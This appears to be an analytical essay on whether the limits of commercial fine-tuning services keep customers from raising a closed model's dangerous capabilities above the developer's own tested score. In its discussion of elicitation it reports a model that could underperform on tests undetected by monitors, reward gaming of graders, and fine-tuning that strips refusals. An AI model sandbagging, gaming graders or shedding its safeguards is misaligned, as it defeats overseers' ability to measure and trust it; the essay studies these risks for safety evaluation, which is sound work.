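# Do the limits of commercial fine-tuning services cap what customers can add to a closed AI model?

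## What a fine-tuning service is and what is claimed from its limits

A large language model is a program that writes text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. A law firm might fine-tune a model to sort contracts into the firm's own categories, and an online shop might fine-tune one to answer complaints in the shop's tone. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), people usually fine-tune to improve performance on a specific task and to lower costs, since a tuned model can work with shorter instructions and a small model can take over work from a larger one.

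Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and train these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private, and their models are called closed. A fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a closed model without holding its weights. The provider trains the model on the customer's data and sells the customer access to the result. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that let customers fine-tune their models or had announced that they would. OpenAI has since begun to withdraw its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

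### Three ways to train a model further

Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one according to those probabilities, and repeats. All the fine-tuning methods change the model's weights a little at a time to make some continuations more likely and others less. They differ in how the customer indicates which continuations to favour.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples that each pair a prompt with the desired answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to those answers. The model picks up whatever features the examples share, including any flaws. OpenAI recommends the method for setting a format or tone, correcting failures to follow instructions, and bringing out knowledge the model already has. For entirely new knowledge, it suggests giving the model documents along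 with the question instead.

In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer for each prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the algorithm, includes an example about the weather in San Francisco. The preferred answer gives the cloud cover, the high and the low, while the other says only that it is not particularly cold. The customer doesn't have to explain why one answer is better, so the method suits matters of taste, where several answers would be acceptable. OpenAI advises against using it to teach completely new tasks.

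In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is code or a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. The service works through the data set, sampling several answers to each prompt, grading them, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model fills in security questionnaires for a fictional company, answering "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explaining why. One grader checks the verdict against the correct one, and a second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1. Each counts for half, so a correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.5 scores 0.75.

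The reinforcement method can only improve a model on tasks it sometimes gets right. If the model fails a task on every attempt, all its answers earn the same score, so the algorithm has no better answers to reinforce. OpenAI tells customers not to expect a gain in that case. It also warns that a model may learn to score well with the grader without being correct.

### One job from upload to use

Suppose the law firm buys supervised fine-tuning from OpenAI. Its staff write their examples in a text file, one per line, each a short conversation that ends in the right answer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones and adding more only if those help. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The staff also hold back some examples so that they can compare the tuned model with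 the original on contracts not used in training.

Customers upload a training file and create a job. OpenAI requires them to specify only the starting model, the file and the method. The starting model can be one they have already tuned, so one job can build on another.

Before training begins, the provider screens the data for harmful content. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI does this when the customer starts the job rather than when they upload the file, and a file that has passed once can be reused without delay. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and names the categories so the customer can correct the file.

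Training then runs on the provider's machines, and the firm can follow it on a dashboard but takes no part in it. Google Cloud may move the computation to another region where chips are available, without the customer noticing. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each epoch (one full pass through the data) and keeps the last three. The earlier copies are useful when the final one has memorised the examples and does worse on new contracts.

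After training, OpenAI and Microsoft test the model for harmful answers and refuse to deploy it if it fails. If it passes, the customer uses it through the same interface as the provider's ordinary models, sending it text over the internet and receiving text back. The provider can also monitor the model after deployment. When OpenAI opened GPT‑4o, then a leading model, to fine-tuning, it said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored their use. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of abuse and may then review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers.

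### Who decides what

The customer writes the training data, and for a reinforcement job the grader as well, and picks a method and a starting model from the provider's lists. It can also adjust a few settings. For preference fine-tuning, OpenAI lets the customer set the number of epochs (passes through the data), the number of examples processed at a time, a multiplier on the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), and beta, a number that controls how closely the tuned model keeps to its earlier behaviour. Google Cloud lets the customer set the number of epochs, the multiplier and the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights that the service trains while the original weights stay fixed. It recommends leaving all of these at their defaults for a first job.

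The provider decides everything else. It chooses which models can be tuned, writes the training algorithm, selects the hardware, and sets the base learning rate to which the customer's multiplier applies. It also sets the level at which a tuned model fails the safety tests. Google Cloud presents this arrangement as a convenience because the customer need not find chips or write training code, and for a law firm it surely is one. The provider also controls how long the tuned model lasts. Under OpenAI's timetable, a tuned model stops working when the company retires its base model.

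The customer never sees the model's weights, before or after tuning. Google Cloud returns an endpoint, an address to which the customer's software can send text. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that tuned models hosted from its general catalogue "can't be downloaded", although each is available only to the customer who tuned it, who may delete it at any time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also stores and manages its customers' models itself, according to its *Encryption of custom models*. The customer therefore cannot continue the training with a method that the provider does not sell, or inspect the tuned model's weights to see what the training changed.

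None of this applies to an open-weight model. Someone who downloads one, such as Meta's Llama-2-Chat, can train it on any data and with any algorithm, including one they write themselves, for as long as their money and hardware last. They can change all of the weights instead of a small added set. Nobody screens the examples or tests the result before it runs, and the developer cannot take the copy back or switch it off.

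Stanford HAI's researchers argued that the two kinds of model are closer in practice than this suggests, because a fine-tuning service brings a closed model's risk much nearer to that of an open-weight model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its service, and Llama-2-Chat as well, and found that a small amount of training made both comply with a broad range of harmful requests. Even harmless data weakened the refusals somewhat. Both models are now old. By the researchers' own interpretation, the training added no new harmful behaviour and only removed the guardrails on what the models could already do, so the result doesn't show whether customers can use a service to give a model new abilities.

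### Elicitation, inability and the ceiling

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because it refuses to answer, or because the tester worded the question badly or did not provide a tool the task needs. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to get a model's best performance on a test, so that only low ability can explain a low score.

Refusals make it hard to measure dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, because developers train their models to decline such requests and a refusal scores the same as ignorance. A developer can get round this by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version trained not to refuse. It can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject itself, with its own staff, its own choice of method and no screening of the data, to find out before release how high the score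 will go. This takes more effort than prompting, but it gives a better idea of what a determined person could get out of the model.

Developers can use these measurements in a kind of safety argument called an inability argument. A developer sets in advance a score at which a model would become dangerous. If the best score it can elicit stays below that threshold, it can argue that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm. This argument does not depend on guardrails, because users who talk the released model out of its refusals are left with something like the helpful-only model, which already scored below the threshold. In an argument from safeguards, the developer allows that the model might be capable of serious harm and relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to prevent it.

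A fine-tuning service makes the inability argument harder to apply. A customer who trains the model further is no longer using the model that the developer tested, and the developer cannot run its full set of capability tests on every customer's model. One way to extend the argument to these models is to claim that no customer can score higher than the developer did in its own unrestricted run, because customers have fewer methods and settings, must use data that passes a screen, and have no access to the weights.

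Let *D* be the developer's score on a test of some dangerous capability, *C* the best score any customer could reach through the service, and *T* the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. The argument is that *C* ≤ *D* < *T*. The developer can check *D* < *T* by measurement, but it infers *C* ≤ *D* from the limits of the service. That inference has to hold for the most skilled customer with the best data as well as for the law firm with its fifty contracts.

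## The argument that customers will gain less than the developer

The inference that *C* ≤ *D* starts from the fact that a fine-tuning service runs the provider's own training code, so the developer can do anything its customers can do and much more. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally that testing a model for misuse works only if the testers are better than attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. This is more plausible if testers have something attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the freedom to fine-tune for the dangerous task itself. That advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret, and Barnett and Thiergart judged developers' security to be far from good enough to keep out a determined state.

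### A bound on what the developer could reach

Let S(m, d) be the score a model gets on a dangerous-capability test after training by method m on data d. The method covers the algorithm, the settings and the length of training. The data cover the examples and, in reinforcement fine-tuning, the tasks and the grader. Let M_c be the set of methods open to customers and M_dev the set open to the developer. M_c is a subset of M_dev, so on any one data set d:

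best S(m, d) over M_c ≤ best S(m, d) over M_dev

The inequality needs no experiment to support it, because adding options to a search can't lower the best result. But its right-hand side is the score the developer would get by trying every method it has. The developer actually reports S(m_dev, d_dev), the score from the method it used on the data it had. Each run costs money, and no developer tries more than a small part of the possible methods, so a customer limited to the smaller set may find a combination that the developer could have tried but didn't. The inequality also compares the two sides on the same data, whereas a customer brings its own.

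The gap between the customer and the developer therefore has two parts:

S(m_c, d_c) − S(m_dev, d_dev) = [S(m_c, d_c) − S(m_dev, d_c)] + [S(m_dev, d_c) − S(m_dev, d_dev)]

The first bracket is the method penalty, the change in score from replacing the developer's method with the service's while keeping the customer's data. The second is the data advantage, the change from replacing the developer's data with the customer's while keeping the developer's method.

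In an invented example, the developer's run scores 40 out of 100. A customer has better data, and the developer's method would score 50 with it. The customer can use only the service's method, which scores 45 with the same data. The method penalty is 45 − 50 = −5 and the data advantage is 50 − 40 = +10, so the customer ends up 5 points above the developer's score, the supposed ceiling.

Whether those 5 points matter depends on the danger threshold *T*. If *T* is 60, the ceiling has failed but the model is still safe. If *T* is 44, the developer has correctly reported a score below the threshold but is selling access to a model that a customer can push above it.

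In practice, probably nobody will know the 50, because the customer lacks the developer's method and the developer lacks the customer's data when it runs its tests. The developer can estimate the effect of the restrictions by running its own data through the service. If that scores 38, the penalty appears to be 2 points instead of 5, since a restriction can hurt more on some data than on others. The customer's data advantage is then 45 − 38 = 7 points, and the total is still +5. A developer that publishes only the 2-point penalty has shown that its service is weaker than its own tools, but has left out the customer's data advantage.

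The penalty can even be negative, meaning that the service does better on the customer's data than m_dev, the method the developer chose for its own data. Because the service's methods are a subset of the developer's, some method in the developer's set does at least as well on the customer's data as the service does, but that method need not be m_dev.

Sources disagree about how much a customer loses by having only supervised fine-tuning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate but nothing a person can only judge, and the model becomes at best as good as its demonstrator. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, think this puts the limit in the wrong place. The training rule is the same whether the examples are a human expert's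 answers, the best answers from a long automated search, or the work of a stronger model. I find Li and Liu more convincing, and their point weakens the case for a ceiling on what customers can add, because a customer can make up for a weak method by putting more work into the data.

### What the claim needs

For *C* ≤ *D* < *T* to follow from the developer's score and the service's limits, four things have to be true.

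1. The restrictions bind. A restriction binds if lifting it would raise the customer's score. A cap on epochs costs nothing if the model stops improving before it reaches the cap, and a limit on one job costs little if the customer can start a second job from the result, as OpenAI allows.

2. The developer searched well enough. Barnett and Thiergart's warning is that a test shows the least a model can do and never the most. Their example is a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and working procedures, and it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt. Training has similar gaps. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to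 bring out an ability that they had deliberately hidden, but that fine-tuning may be unreliable where nobody can supply such demonstrations. A model could also hold back on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its flagship model, when the testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing.

3. The developer's data are at least as good as any customer's. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out how a developer could argue that its model is too weak to help with cyberattacks, and they list this as one of the ways the argument can fail. A state may own a private database of software vulnerabilities that the developer has never seen, and better demonstrations can produce better performance. Companies have private data as well, and the start-up Cosine used its own to build Genie,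 a coding system, on a tuned GPT‑4o.

4. The developer states a margin. Since neither its search nor its data will be perfect, *T* has to sit above *D* by more than the likely error, and the developer has to give the figure before it sees the score. Goemans and colleagues rely on conservative thresholds for just this purpose. The size of the margin is mostly guesswork so far. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), on rules that would apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, suggests a buffer of about a factor of ten for later improvements. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one developer's framework on how it allowed for such improvements, the mark was 25%.

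The third premise seems weakest to me. The developer can test its restrictions and spend more on its search, but it can't inspect data it doesn't have.

An argument with these premises is partly a control argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, distinguishes inability arguments, which must hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction, from control arguments, which rely on the developer's restrictions. The guide compares them to two reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond, that he is an infant or that he is in jail. *D* < *T* is an inability claim, but *C* ≤ *D* is a control claim, so whoever asserts it has to show that the restrictions work.

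If the developer's run had reached the highest score possible with any method and data, no one could beat *D* even with the weights, and the restrictions would be unnecessary. When the run falls short, the ceiling holds if the restrictions lower the best customer's score by at least as much as imperfect search and data lowered the developer's. In the invented example, suppose the highest possible score is 55. The developer fell 15 points short of it and the customer only 10, so the ceiling does not hold.

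### Uncovering an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by removing refusals, which uncovers an ability the model already had, or by teaching it something it couldn't do before. A developer needs different tests for these two gains.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that OpenAI researchers ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a general test of graduate-level science. They then trained it on biology and on computer security to see how much more they could add. On one set of written questions about making a biological threat, the released model scored about 0 because it refused. After the biology training,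 which also rewarded compliance, it passed the approximate human expert score of 20%. The researchers attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. In security, where the model had never refused the test questions, training helped little.

Testing a helpful-only model gives a good estimate of what customers gain by removing refusals, since a customer who does only that ends up with roughly the same model. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 in 2026 and found it well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself.

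The same test can't measure what teaching would add. In the notation above, a helpful-only score is S(m, d) where d is data that teach only compliance. A customer who trains the model on a thousand expert solutions to a hard laboratory problem is using a different d. The helpful-only score is where that customer starts. To estimate how much the training will add, the developer has to train the model on the dangerous subject itself, and the quality of the training data limits the estimate.

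The line between the two is less clean than this makes it sound. Li and Liu draw it by asking which answers a model can produce in practice, within some limit on the number of attempts. Training that makes reachable answers more frequent is capability elicitation, and training that brings new answers within reach is capability creation. For reinforcement learning that has to stay close to the original model, they give a formula for when a rare answer a overtakes a common answer b:

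log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here p is an answer's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is the grader's score, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the wrong answer starts out 100 times as likely as the right one. Since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, the right answer becomes the more likely one once its score exceeds the wrong answer's by more than about 4.6β. Training can therefore make a very rare answer the usual one quite suddenly, without adding any new ability. If an answer's probability starts at zero, no reward is large enough to make the model give it.

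*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an experiment on 29 school maths problems that a small open model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model succeeded on 23.5% of single random attempts, but it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. Training had made it reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. A developer would miss this gain if it gave its helpful-only model one attempt per question, but would catch most of it if it allowed many.

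Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the original model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that all the reasoning paths are already in the original model and that training with automatically checked answers adds none. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats the question as open. The 2026 experiments suggest that short training mainly uncovers existing ability, while long training can add a modest amount if the model has room to improve. If the sceptics are right, a developer that removes refusals and samples many answers has nearly found the limit of what customers can achieve with reinforcement learning. Their result doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning. In Li and Liu's account, demonstrations can carry information that the original model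 lacked, so a customer with unusual data could achieve what the developer didn't.

### The strongest case for the claim

The argument for a ceiling is stronger than the algebra suggests, because customers like the one in the invented example may be rare. Wallace and colleagues modelled an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software, specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. A typical fine-tuning job is far smaller. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers paid OpenAI $17.42 and $37.95 to tune a small model on two public collections of instructions. A customer can spend far more, but matching the developer's effort would take a similar budget, spent on a narrower choice of methods.

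Expertise is a bigger obstacle than money. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology data took more skill to assemble than a novice is likely to have. So the people best able to build the data set that would make a model dangerous are those who need its help least. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about states, which may find it easier to pursue an attack directly than to spend heavily on drawing out the abilities of a model that is only about as capable as a human.

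There may also be little left to teach the model. Wallace and colleagues thought their security training added so little because gpt-oss already had extensive training in using tools and carrying out long tasks, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as poor use of time. A customer's few hundred examples are unlikely to fix those failures. In that case, *D* is close to what anyone could reach, whatever the service allows.

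I think this makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that a customer will exceed the ceiling for a given model and a given dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart add that states would have reason to invest if a model, even one that performs below human level, could automate attacks at scale. A customer could also exceed the ceiling without meaning harm. As Wallace and colleagues point out, dangerous ability can be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, and the firms that do such work have the experts and the data.

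The provider's remaining advantages apply after a customer passes *D*. The training data and every request pass through the provider's machines, so an attacker has to leave evidence with the company looking for it. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that this makes the provider responsible for safety, and that it may face legal liability if a tuned model does harm.

The provider can also delete a dangerous tuned model when it finds one, and close the service to everyone if the problem is general. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that stripping out refusals is much cheaper once the weights are public, and can't be undone. The power to shut off access is no evidence for *C* ≤ *D*, because it doesn't lower any customer's score, but it reduces the harm from a wrong estimate of *C* if the company notices in time and is willing to act. Goemans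 and colleagues doubt both conditions, because harm from a new kind of attack could come faster than monitoring can detect it, and developers have strong incentives to keep a model on the market.

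## Which models can be tuned, and by whom

The provider first decides which of its models customers may train. If it keeps its newest model off the fine-tuning service, customers can still write better prompts and connect better tools, but the developer can do both and also train the model. The inference that *C* ≤ *D* is therefore about as safe as it can be for a model outsiders can't train, however good a customer's data are. It can still fail if outsiders prompt the model more skilfully than the developer did.

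Customers can still tune the older or smaller models that a provider lists. Each has its own *D* and its own distance from the danger threshold *T*. A weak model starts further below *T*, so a customer's training has to add more to reach it. Being restricted to these models has probably held customers back more than any limit on how they train. A provider can remove this restriction in a day, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on it.

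### OpenAI closes its service

In June 2026, OpenAI's guides listed the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini, a small model that works through a problem before it answers, for reinforcement fine-tuning. Both date from April 2025, according to the dates in the models' full names. The guides listed no GPT-5 models, although OpenAI was by then telling customers of its older models to move to GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6.

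OpenAI has also been reducing the number of customers who can use the list. It says it shut out newcomers in May 2026 and, on 2 July, stopped accepting jobs from any organisation that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. An attacker can therefore no longer open an account and start training, and would need control of an organisation that tuned a model before May and has used one regularly since. Those organisations all have a history with the company, but there could still be many of them, because OpenAI counted thousands of organisations and hundreds of thousands of tuned models as early as April 2024. On 6 January 2027 these customers will also lose the ability to start jobs.

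Reinforcement fine-tuning ends first. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of o4-mini and its tuned versions for 23 October 2026, and the date still stood on 7 October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a technology blog post. Since o4-mini was the only model in the reinforcement guide, active customers have no reinforcement option for the service's last eleven weeks under this timetable. GPT-5.6 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, wasn't on the list of tunable models. The smallest GPT-4.1 model shuts down the same day, which leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both for supervised fine-tuning.

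After 6 January, the tuned versions of those two models will keep answering requests until OpenAI retires the base models, so the risk from these tuned versions will continue after training ends. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

OpenAI doesn't describe the closure as a safety measure in its notices. The closure has the same effect on what customers can add to a model whatever the reason for it, but if the reason was commercial, OpenAI may also have a commercial reason to reopen the service.

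### Google opens its newer models

Google's list looked similar to OpenAI's for a while. In December 2025 Google Cloud gave data limits for five tunable models, all from the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 generations. In April 2026 a customer running a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's developer forum, "When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models". No third-generation model was tunable at that point, and the customer had to plan for Google to retire 2.5 Pro.

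The answer came in stages over the next seven months. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, a dated log of changes to the platform on which Google sells its models, records the following steps:

- On 20 May 2026 Google opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limited access.
- On 15 June it offered reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash as a public preview, an early version that anyone may try. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model followed a week later.
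- On 19 October it moved supervised fine-tuning of its third-generation models from preview to general availability, its label for finished products, and added Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
- On 20 November it added Gemini 3.8 Flash, again for supervised fine-tuning.

At first customers had to ask for access. In *Allowlist request*, another forum post, a customer building a real-time interview product said Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wasn't among the models his project could tune, and asked Google to add the project to the allowlist. The public preview in June removed most of that obstacle, a few weeks after OpenAI stopped taking new customers.

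Flash and Flash-Lite are Google's faster and cheaper lines, and Pro is its larger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tunable in December 2025, but customers who relied on it expected Google to retire it on 17 June 2026. According to a later post about *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, the expected date was 17 October. If Google retired it then, its fine-tuning list has had no Pro model since, because every third-generation model it has opened to tuning is a Flash or a Flash-Lite.

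As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud also listed no fine-tuning for its newest generation, Gemini 4. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to its cloud customers on 13 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November. This may only be a delay. Gemini 3.5 Flash became tunable about a month after its release, 3.8 Flash after 79 days and 3.5 Flash-Lite after 90, so the six-week wait for Argon is within Google's usual range. Google has also sold tuning of a Pro model before.

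Reinforcement fine-tuning remains available at Google after o4-mini's shutdown date. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as supported models. Customers can write their own graders and run a reinforcement job on top of an earlier supervised one. Reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks the model always fails, so a customer can first use demonstrations to bring a task within the model's reach, then use reinforcement to make the model reliable at it.

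### Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral

Amazon announced in 2024 that customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, through its cloud service, and it has also offered tuning of its own Nova models. Anthropic has since released several newer generations of models. Google Cloud added one of these, Claude Haiku 5.5, to its catalogue in October 2026, but without tuning. The option to tune Claude 3 Haiku is therefore little evidence of what customers could do with Anthropic's current models.

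OpenAI addressed its closing notice to developers on its own platform, so the notice's dates don't establish which models customers of Microsoft's separate fine-tuning service can train, or until when. Showing that nobody can tune a given OpenAI model therefore requires checking both services.

Mistral, a French developer, opened a fine-tuning service in June 2024. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can tune those models elsewhere, whether or not the service lists them.

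These are mostly starting points, and any of the three companies may have changed its list since. The comparison below covers only OpenAI and Google. A recent large model on one of the other lists would weaken the case that availability is the strongest limit.

### How far behind the frontier the tunable models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives o4-mini 146.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, 167. The gap is 20.5 points. The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, which allows a rough conversion into time:

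20.5 / 15 ≈ 1.4 years, and 20.5 / 14 ≈ 1.5 years

So OpenAI's customers were training a model about 16 to 18 months behind the company's best. The models' dates are consistent with this estimate, as OpenAI dated o4-mini to 16 April 2025 and began to release Astra on 3 September 2026, sixteen and a half months later. The gap will probably widen once customers can no longer tune o4-mini, because GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers as o4-mini does. While the list of tunable models stays the same, the frontier moves away from it by a little over a point a month.

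Fine-tuning is unlikely to close a gap like that on every kind of task. A customer trains a model for one task or a few, while the index covers many, and a few thousand examples of contract review won't make a model better at mathematics. OpenAI seems to expect newer untuned models to outperform older tuned ones on ordinary work too. It advises customers who lose access to a tuned GPT-4 to move to an untuned GPT-5.5, and those who lose a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to move to an untuned GPT-5.4 mini.

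The gap is much smaller at Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September 2026 and became tunable on 20 November. At 14 to 15 points a year, the frontier moves about three points in those 79 days. The full gap also includes the distance between a Flash model and Google's best, which can't be worked out from the dates. Even so, a developer who relies on an 18-month lag at OpenAI can't apply the same reasoning to Google, and a customer turned away by one company can go to the other.

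A general index is also a poor guide to performance in a narrow domain, where tuning has its effect. If a new model beats an old one by 20 points on average, the old one could still do better on one kind of laboratory protocol or one class of software flaw after training on the right examples. Tests of dangerous capability are about that narrow. The size of the general gap doesn't indicate how often a tuned older model would do better.

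Google's handling of Gemini 3.8 Flash hints that fine-tuning of small models is worth worrying about. On 16 September, two weeks after the model's release, Google Cloud offered a version further trained for cybersecurity, but only to customers on an approved list. Google evidently thought that a specialised version of a Flash model needed guarding. Two months later, it let ordinary customers do their own supervised training on the same base model. Their training isn't equivalent to Google's, which used its own methods and data. Google may also have restricted the cybersecurity version partly because it refuses fewer requests. That would make the restriction a matter of safeguards and only weak evidence of added skill.

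An older model's general weaknesses, like the poor use of time that Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss, should matter more in a long intrusion than in answering short questions that depend on specialist knowledge. Specialised examples do little to remove those weaknesses, but on the short questions good data can make up more of the gap with newer models. If that is right, the age of the tunable models protects better against autonomous hacking than against expert advice on a single technical step.

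The danger a tuned older model adds depends on how it compares with the provider's newest model, which customers can already use without tuning. Someone with bad intentions might prefer the older model if tuning makes it better at their task, or if the newest model refuses the task and the tuned one doesn't. The older model's weaker general ability makes the first case less likely but doesn't affect the second.

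### Customers who get more than the public list

Some customers have had better access than the public service gives, and any cap on what customers can add to a closed model has to apply to them too. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes two such arrangements.

In the first, assisted fine-tuning, OpenAI's technical staff work with the customer and use techniques that the public service doesn't offer, including extra training settings and other kinds of adapter, at a larger scale. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent several weeks with OpenAI tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported that the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, the model's accuracy in recognising what callers wanted rose by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. SK Telecom also had a stronger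 model to tune than GPT-3.5, with which the public service had opened in August 2023.

The second arrangement goes further and changes the main stages of training. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had already tried writing better prompts, supplying documents with each question, and using ordinary fine-tuning, but these didn't give the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a model for Harvey on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (usually words or parts of words) and changed every step of the process, including the use of lawyers' feedback at the end. According to OpenAI, the new model gave 83% more factual responses, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

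These are a vendor's figures for its own product, without the underlying scores or the number of comparisons. Still, ordinary fine-tuning fell short for Harvey and the developer's methods succeeded, as one would expect if the service's limits restrict what customers can add. But once Harvey had the developer's methods as well as a large specialist data set, its disadvantage in methods more or less disappeared while its advantage in data remained.

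This weakens the ceiling argument less than it might seem to. A customer in such a programme shares its data with the developer's researchers and works with them for weeks or months. OpenAI had met with dozens of customers when it announced the expansion, and a developer could run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on dozens of models, but not on every model that customers train through the public service. A developer could reasonably limit its claim to self-service customers and handle custom projects individually, as long as it says so. The closing notice that OpenAI added to the announcement in May 2026 covers the fine-tuning platform and doesn't mention the custom programme, so it doesn't show that the programme has ended too.

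Other customers have had early access to the ordinary service. A handful of what OpenAI calls trusted partners tested GPT-4o fine-tuning for a couple of months before it opened on 20 August 2024. Cosine used that time to set a record on a coding benchmark, and Distyl took first place on a test of turning questions into database queries. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was testing reinforcement fine-tuning with selected customers on GPT-5, which is about four months newer than o4-mini. A public list of tunable models can therefore leave out models that some customers can already tune.

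Some security firms now get more from the newest models without doing any training. Google Cloud offers approved customers versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon for defensive cybersecurity. These customers can't tune the models, but the gap between the public product and the strongest version available outside Google is already smaller for them.

### A list that keeps changing

The table sets out the main changes at OpenAI and Google, including those that OpenAI has scheduled.

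| Date | Change | Effect on what customers can tune |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI opens GPT-3.5 to self-service tuning | Grows |
| August 2024 | OpenAI adds GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Grows |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI stops accepting new organisations | Shrinks |
| 20 May 2026 | Google adds Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limited access | Grows |
| 1 June 2026 | Google retires Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite | Shrinks |
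| 15 June 2026 | Google adds reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grows |
| 2 July 2026 | OpenAI stops accepting jobs from inactive organisations | Shrinks |
| 19 October 2026 | Google adds Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grows |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's date for retiring o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano | Shrinks |
| 20 November 2026 | Google adds Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grows |
| 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's date for the end of all new jobs | Shrinks |

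OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, or three for a specialised variant, unless safety or legal compliance calls for faster retirement. New models often become tunable without notice, so an outside reviewer usually finds out on the day that a stronger model can be tuned. The developer knows sooner and has time to do its own unrestricted tuning run on the new model first, but it will do so only if it treats opening a model to tuning as a decision that needs fresh evidence.

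The rules on how long tuned models keep working have also changed. Digital Matters points out that OpenAI's page still carries two notices from 2023 under which tuned models would keep working after their base models retired, a policy the 2026 timetable ends. Anyone writing a safety argument in 2023 would have had to treat old tuned models as permanent, but most of them can now be given an end date.

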